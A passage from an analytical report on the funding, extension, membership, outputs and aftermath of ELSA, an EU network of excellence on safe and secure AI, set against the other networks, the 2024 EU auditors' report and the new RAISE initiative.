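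Public figures are easy to find for only two of the seven. Gateway to Research, UKRI's database of grants, lists an award of £433,595 to the University of Birmingham, which covered the full cost of its part of the project. The university says the money came through Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that works with business. Lancaster University's *Lancaster Professor part of 10M Euro new European AI centre of excellence* gives the university's funding as "just under 500,000 Euro".

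| Member | National funding scheme | Award |
|---|---|---|
| University of Birmingham | UK guarantee | £433,595 |
| Lancaster University | UK guarantee | Just under €500,000 |
| University of Oxford | UK guarantee | No figure found |
| Alan Turing Institute | UK guarantee | No figure found |
| EPFL | SERI direct funding | No figure found |
| ETH Zurich | SERI direct funding | No figure found |
| NVIDIA (Swiss branch) | SERI direct funding | No figure found |

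For the five members without a figure, the table gives the funding scheme open to them. NVIDIA may not have claimed any public money.

Birmingham's award was worth about €500,000, assuming €1.15 to the pound. Together, Birmingham and Lancaster received about €1 million, which leaves roughly €1.5 million of the announced €2.5 million for the other five. Birmingham and Lancaster each received more than any member on the EU grant except CISPA and the Computer Vision Center.

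Lancaster's award is large because Angelov leads both the work package on human agency and oversight and the grand challenge on human-in-the-loop decision making, with the Alan Turing Institute and Birmingham as partners. Lancaster is outside the EU and the EU did not pay it, yet it was in charge of one of the network's three required subjects. Without the British government's guarantee, ELSA would have had to find other money for this work or another member to lead it.

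Both countries later became associated, but too late to change ELSA's funding. The United Kingdom's association began in January 2024 and covers competitions from the 2024 work programme onwards. Switzerland signed its agreement on 10 November 2025, effective from the start of that year. ELSA's topic dates from 2021, so its British and Swiss members stayed with their national funders. UKRI promised to keep supporting projects already under the guarantee, and SERI promised to fund Swiss partners for a project's entire duration if the Swiss parliament approves the budget.

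## The extension, the end of the project and later EU policy, 2022 to 2026

In their first periodic report, which covers the project's first 18 months to the end of February 2024, ELSA's members asked to extend the three-year project by at least one year. They argued that Europe should use the momentum the network had built. They also offered to act as a think tank for the new AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps enforce the EU's AI Act.

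The Commission agreed to extend the project by twelve months. CISPA announced the decision on 17 June 2025, less than eleven weeks before the project was due to end. Engel attributed the extension to ELSA's leading research and "high-impact results", and added that members could now do more research on large language models and continue to advise the AI Office. Lancaster University's *Lancaster research benefits from extension to European AI centre of excellence* puts more weight on developments outside the project, mainly the growing need for research on foundation models and the arrival of the AI Act. Both accounts come from members that benefited from the extension, and neither quotes the Commission's reasons.

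The members' main evidence of success was the number of papers they published. They counted more than 120 by February 2024 and more than 220 by June 2025, or six to seven a month in both periods. The larger figure covers every paper that acknowledges ELSA, and researchers often acknowledge several funders in one paper. Even if ELSA had spent its whole €9.9 million on those 220 papers, each would have received only €45,000, enough to pay a researcher earning €100,000 a year for less than six months.

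The total number of papers the network produced is unclear. Angelov's slides from April 2026 give "more than 200", 80% of them at top venues, but the count from ten months earlier was higher. The slides also describe the research agenda as due for an update in 2025, so some slides probably come from an older presentation.

Publication at selective conferences shows that other researchers thought well of the work, but it is little evidence of whether ELSA's methods reached readiness levels 4 to 5, as the Commission required. Engel's other figure is more relevant to readiness. The Innovation Radar, a Commission database of promising results from EU projects, listed six innovations from ELSA.

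### Whether the fourth year brought new money

The extension probably brought no additional EU money. University of Cagliari's *ELSA Project* gives the duration as September 2022 to August 2026 and the budget as €7,434,058.75, the same as the original EU grant. Cagliari may have updated the dates and forgotten the budget. But neither CISPA nor Lancaster named a new sum when they announced the extension, and both had good reason to publicise one. Lancaster does write of an "extension of ELSA's funding", though this may only mean that members had longer to spend the original grant.

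Such an arrangement is known as a no-cost extension. It lowers the average yearly funding by a quarter:

| | Total | Average over three years | Average over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU grant | €7.43 million | €2.48 million | €1.86 million |
| EU, British and Swiss money | About €9.9 million | €3.3 million | €2.5 million |

If there was no new money, members must have paid for the fourth year with money left over from the first three. Research projects normally underspend somewhat, because universities can take months to fill a post. The amount ELSA had left in August 2025 is not public, and no final report that would settle the question is readily available.

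It is less clear how the seven British and Swiss members funded the extra year. Their money came from national funders, so the Commission could give them more time but not more money. SERI had promised to fund projects for their entire duration, which should cover the extra year, while UKRI had promised continued support in less specific terms. Lancaster describes its award of just under €500,000 as funding for the "initial run" and says that Angelov's work would continue for another year. It does not say whether UKRI added money or the university made the first award last longer.

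### New members in the final year

Later in 2025, ELLIS announced that fifteen more institutions had joined ELSA, bringing the network to 41 members. It named only fourteen:

| Country | New members |
|---|---|
| Portugal | Institute for Systems and Robotics, INESC-ID, Instituto de Telecomunicações, Instituto Superior Técnico |
| Austria | Graz University of Technology, Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University, Institute of Science and Technology Austria |
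| Germany | Friedrich Schiller University Jena, Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry, University of Freiburg |
| Czechia | Czech Technical University in Prague |
| Poland | IDEAS Research Institute |
| Spain | ELLIS Alicante |
| Ukraine | Ukrainian Catholic University |

According to ELLIS Unimore's *ELSA Network Expands with Fifteen New Members*, the newcomers include eleven ELLIS units. The fourteen named institutions belong to ten units, so the unnamed fifteenth member may belong to the eleventh.

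The expansion took ELSA from eight countries to at least thirteen. The new members in Czechia and Poland were the network's first from countries that had joined the EU in 2004 or later. In 2021, the Commission had wanted applicants to address the absence of such countries. However, all the new members already belonged to ELLIS, so ELSA was drawing more on its parent network than on new laboratories.

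ELLIS does not mention any money for the new members, and they probably received no share of the EU grant. If the total stayed the same, any share for them would have had to come from existing members, when the project was close to its end. The new members could still gain from contacts, workshops and perhaps travel grants, but joining so late, and probably without funding, was a much smaller commitment than the founders made.

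### What was left after August 2026

ELSA scheduled its last general assembly for 5 to 7 May 2026 at CISPA in Saarbrücken. According to ELLIS's *Final ELSA General Assembly*, the organisers invited the other networks of excellence, companies and EU policymakers, and offered awards to start-ups that pitched their work. The grant ended on 31 August.

By April, members were already looking for other funding. Angelov listed four projects or bids:

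| Project or bid | Funder | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ELLIOT, on foundation models that handle several kinds of data | Horizon Europe, 2024 call | Listed without a status |
| Unnamed proposal | Horizon Europe, 2025 call | Under review |
| ELLE | Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, the EU's scheme for training researchers | In negotiation |
| Unnamed proposal | German research ministry | In preparation |

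Angelov gives the subject of only one of the four, ELLIOT, and describes it as how to build general-purpose models, without mentioning security. The other three may be closer to ELSA's work, but none of the four is clearly a second network on safe and secure AI.

ELSA's influence may last longer in policy. Its researchers produced an expert study on how to implement Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires companies to make AI-generated content recognisable. They also worked with the non-profit SaferAI on how much AI adds to cybersecurity risks, and joined a panel on "loss of control" at an AI Office workshop. By the end of the project, the network was advising on a wider idea of safety than the engineering one in its 2021 call. Members also sit on the advisory boards of a Swedish research centre and a French research cluster on AI security, which could both continue parts of ELSA's work.

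The shared benchmark website is more vulnerable. Someone has to host it, add new datasets and check submissions, and it is unclear who pays for this now. Machine learning benchmarks go out of date quickly, so the site would soon lose most of its value if it stayed online without updates.

The researchers still have ELLIS, where CISPA coordinates a committee that links the lighthouse projects. This gives ELSA a better chance of lasting cooperation than many of the networks that the auditors criticised in 2009. But ELLIS is four years older than ELSA, so if the members keep working together, much of the credit will belong to ELLIS.

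### One network among nine

The Commission funded nine networks of excellence in AI and robotics over three rounds:

| Call year | Networks |
|---|---|
| 2019 | TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net, AI4Media, ELISE |
| 2021 | ELSA, euROBIN |
| 2022 | dAIEDGE, ELIAS, ENFIELD |

The robotics network euROBIN, which the German Aerospace Center coordinates, began around the same time as ELSA. eeNews Europe's *€12m network to boost AI-based robotics in Europe* reports a budget of €12.5 million and 31 participants from 13 EU member states and Switzerland. Siemens, DHL and Volkswagen are among the participants. The Bristol Robotics Laboratory, which eeNews Europe called the largest in the region, was not a member at the start, and the article linked its absence to Britain's exclusion from Horizon Europe. ELSA, by contrast, had four British members from the start.

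For the 2022 round, the European Commission left the subjects more open. It wanted one kind of network for "next generation AI", meaning new methods and better technical performance, and another for priorities identified by the EU's partnership with the AI industry. Applicants had to show how they would complement the existing networks. The three winners work on AI that runs on devices close to the user (dAIEDGE), AI for sustainability (ELIAS), and trustworthy and energy-efficient AI (ENFIELD). dAIEDGE was the Commission's first network close to the hardware field it had offered in the first competition. ELIAS is still active and plans a winter school with ELLIS in January 2027.

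The European Commission puts its total spending on the networks at over €100 million, so ELSA received at most about 7%, compared with 11% if the nine networks had shared the money equally. The first four networks received about €48 million and euROBIN about €12.5 million, which leaves at least €30 million for the three networks of 2022, or roughly €10 million each. On these rough figures, ELSA's EU grant was one of the smallest of the nine, and perhaps the smallest.

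The Commission also says the networks bring together over 1,000 researchers and 100 industry organisations. If €100 million were divided evenly among the researchers, it would pay for about one year of each person's time. This supports the view that the networks mostly coordinated research that others were paying for. The nine networks named safe and reliable foundation models as a new priority in their joint agenda of 2024, so ELSA's subject was by then a concern for all of them.

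### The 2024 audit of EU spending on AI

In May 2024, the European Court of Auditors published the most detailed outside assessment of the EU's AI funding, a special report titled *EU Artificial intelligence ambition*. The auditors concluded that the EU had so far made little progress in developing Europe's AI ecosystem and had not kept pace with investment in the United States and China. Their review of research funding covered 2014 to 2022, according to Pingen (2024), in *European Court of Auditors' Special Report on EU Efforts*. It therefore includes the call that created ELSA but only the first four months of the project. The main findings are about AI funding as a whole.

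Several of the findings bear on projects like ELSA:

- The EU spent €600 million less on AI in 2021 and 2022 than its target of €2 billion, because Horizon Europe started late.
- No EU body coordinated AI projects across the different funding programmes. Three programmes each paid for a project to classify AI technologies, with no contact between them.
- The Commission did not check after a project ended whether anyone had used the results commercially.
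- AI projects under Horizon 2020 led to an average of 0.65 patent applications for every €10 million, compared with 0.87 for the programme as a whole.

These details come from Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). The article also describes a project on cybersecurity for self-driving cars, a subject close to two of ELSA's use cases. The project's plan for using its results grew from 8 pages in the proposal to 117 in the final version, but nothing reached the market. Robert Praas, an AI specialist at the Brussels think tank CEPS, called the audit accurate and said the EU was doing "too little too late on AI innovation". He suspected the Commission lacked the staff to carry out its plans.

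The finding on duplication is the most awkward for the Commission, because the networks of excellence were its own remedy for that problem. Networks can coordinate their member laboratories, but they have no power over the many EU departments and agencies that award the funding.

Patents are a weaker test of ELSA. At the average rate for AI projects, a grant of its size would lead to about half a patent application. ELSA aimed for laboratory validation and published its papers openly, so a low patent count would not show that it had failed.

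In its formal reply, the European Commission (2024) disputed that spending was low. It said it had put more than €3 billion into AI in 2021 and 2022 through Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme, which funds the rollout of digital technology. The auditors' figures imply about €1.4 billion. Part of the gap may come from what each side counted as AI, which would support the auditors' complaint that the EU had no consistent way to label AI spending.

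The auditors had also criticised the Commission for attracting too little private money. The Commission answered that most of its AI projects were research and innovation actions or coordination actions, for which the EU covers 100% of the costs. ELSA was a research and innovation action, so the companies taking part did not have to match their EU grants with their own money.

The Commission accepted half of the recommendations and rejected the other half:

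| Recommendation | Reply |
|---|---|
| Reassess the EU's AI investment targets | Accepted |
| Agree on national investment targets | Rejected |
| Regularly monitor progress on the EU's AI plan | Accepted |
| Consider a dedicated scheme to finance small AI companies | Rejected |
| Create a single access point to AI facilities | Accepted |
| Label AI spending consistently across the whole EU budget | Rejected |
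| Set performance targets and indicators specific to AI | Rejected |
| Do more to get research results used, for example by following up on projects after they end | Accepted |

It rejected AI-specific indicators because AI changes quickly and the indicators would mean more paperwork for researchers. It said Horizon Europe already collects data on publications and patents. Publication counts are a poor basis for comparing nine networks that were also meant to train students, help companies and unite a scattered field, though the extra paperwork would be a real burden. In November 2024 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed with the auditors that measurable targets were needed, as long as these did not add to anyone's burden.

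The Commission plans to send out a questionnaire asking what became of a grant's results one to four years after the grant ends. For ELSA, this would be between August 2027 and August 2030.

### RAISE and the next networks

In November 2025 the Commission launched the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which it describes as a "virtual institute", with a pilot budget of €107 million from Horizon Europe (European Commission, *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*, 2025). RAISE covers both fundamental research on AI and the use of AI in other sciences, such as medicine or earthquake prediction.

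EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) calls RAISE a "CERN for AI". CLAIRE had used the same comparison for its central hub, but RAISE links laboratories across Europe. The Commission has therefore kept CLAIRE's slogan but again chosen a structure closer to ELLIS's.

EUbusiness' *EU launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* lists €600 million for researchers' access to AI gigafactories (very large computing centres), compared with €75 million for networks of excellence and doctoral networks. The Commission also plans to double Horizon Europe's spending on AI to more than €3 billion a year, according to BayFOR's *EU launches pilot phase for “RAISE”*.

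The closest successor to ELSA's topic is a 2026 competition for a network in fundamental AI research. Ideal-ist's *Apply AI*, a page by national advisers on EU funding, lists a budget of €17 million for a single grant, more than twice what ELSA received from the EU. The format is similar to ELSA's, in that the winners must write a research agenda, supervise PhD students jointly and operate as a virtual institute. They must also work with the existing networks of excellence.

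ELSA's topic called for a network driven by leading researchers. The new topic requires every member to be an institute with its own legal structure, dedicated facilities and a significant number of AI research teams, and to prove its excellence against objective criteria. The new network's stated purpose is to push the frontier of AI and protect Europe's technological sovereignty. The Commission does not mention safety, security or trustworthiness in the text, although the winners could choose to work on them and other Horizon Europe topics may fund such research. It expects the work to reach readiness level 4, slightly lower than the 4 to 5 it wanted from ELSA.

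Few consortia competed this time either. Four applied by the deadline of 15 April 2026, compared with two for ELSA's topic, although twice as much money was available. Stricter conditions for members may have kept some groups out. The Commission rejected one proposal as inadmissible and another as ineligible. The remaining two passed the quality threshold, but together they asked for €34 million and there was enough money for only one, so the other went onto a reserve list. The winner's score appears to have been 12.5 out of 15. In nine of the call's eleven other topics, the lowest winning score was higher.

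The Commission held a separate competition for networks that apply AI in particular sciences. It closed on 21 April 2026, according to HaDEA (2025), the EU agency that manages it. The competition has two topics worth €28 million in total, one on materials science and the other on agriculture and environmental pollution. *AI in Science RAISE 2026*, a presentation on a Slovenian government website, specifies that experts in materials science should lead the materials science network, "not computer scientific AI specialists".

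RAISE was still in its pilot phase when ELSA ended on 31 August 2026. That day, ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026) reported that the Commission was recruiting scientists to help steer it. In October the Commission began collecting pledges of computing power, data and software from outside organisations. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reported that Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind were among the first to sign up. The results for the €17 million network do not name the winner. Ideal-ist expects the Commission to sign the grant agreement by mid-December 2026.
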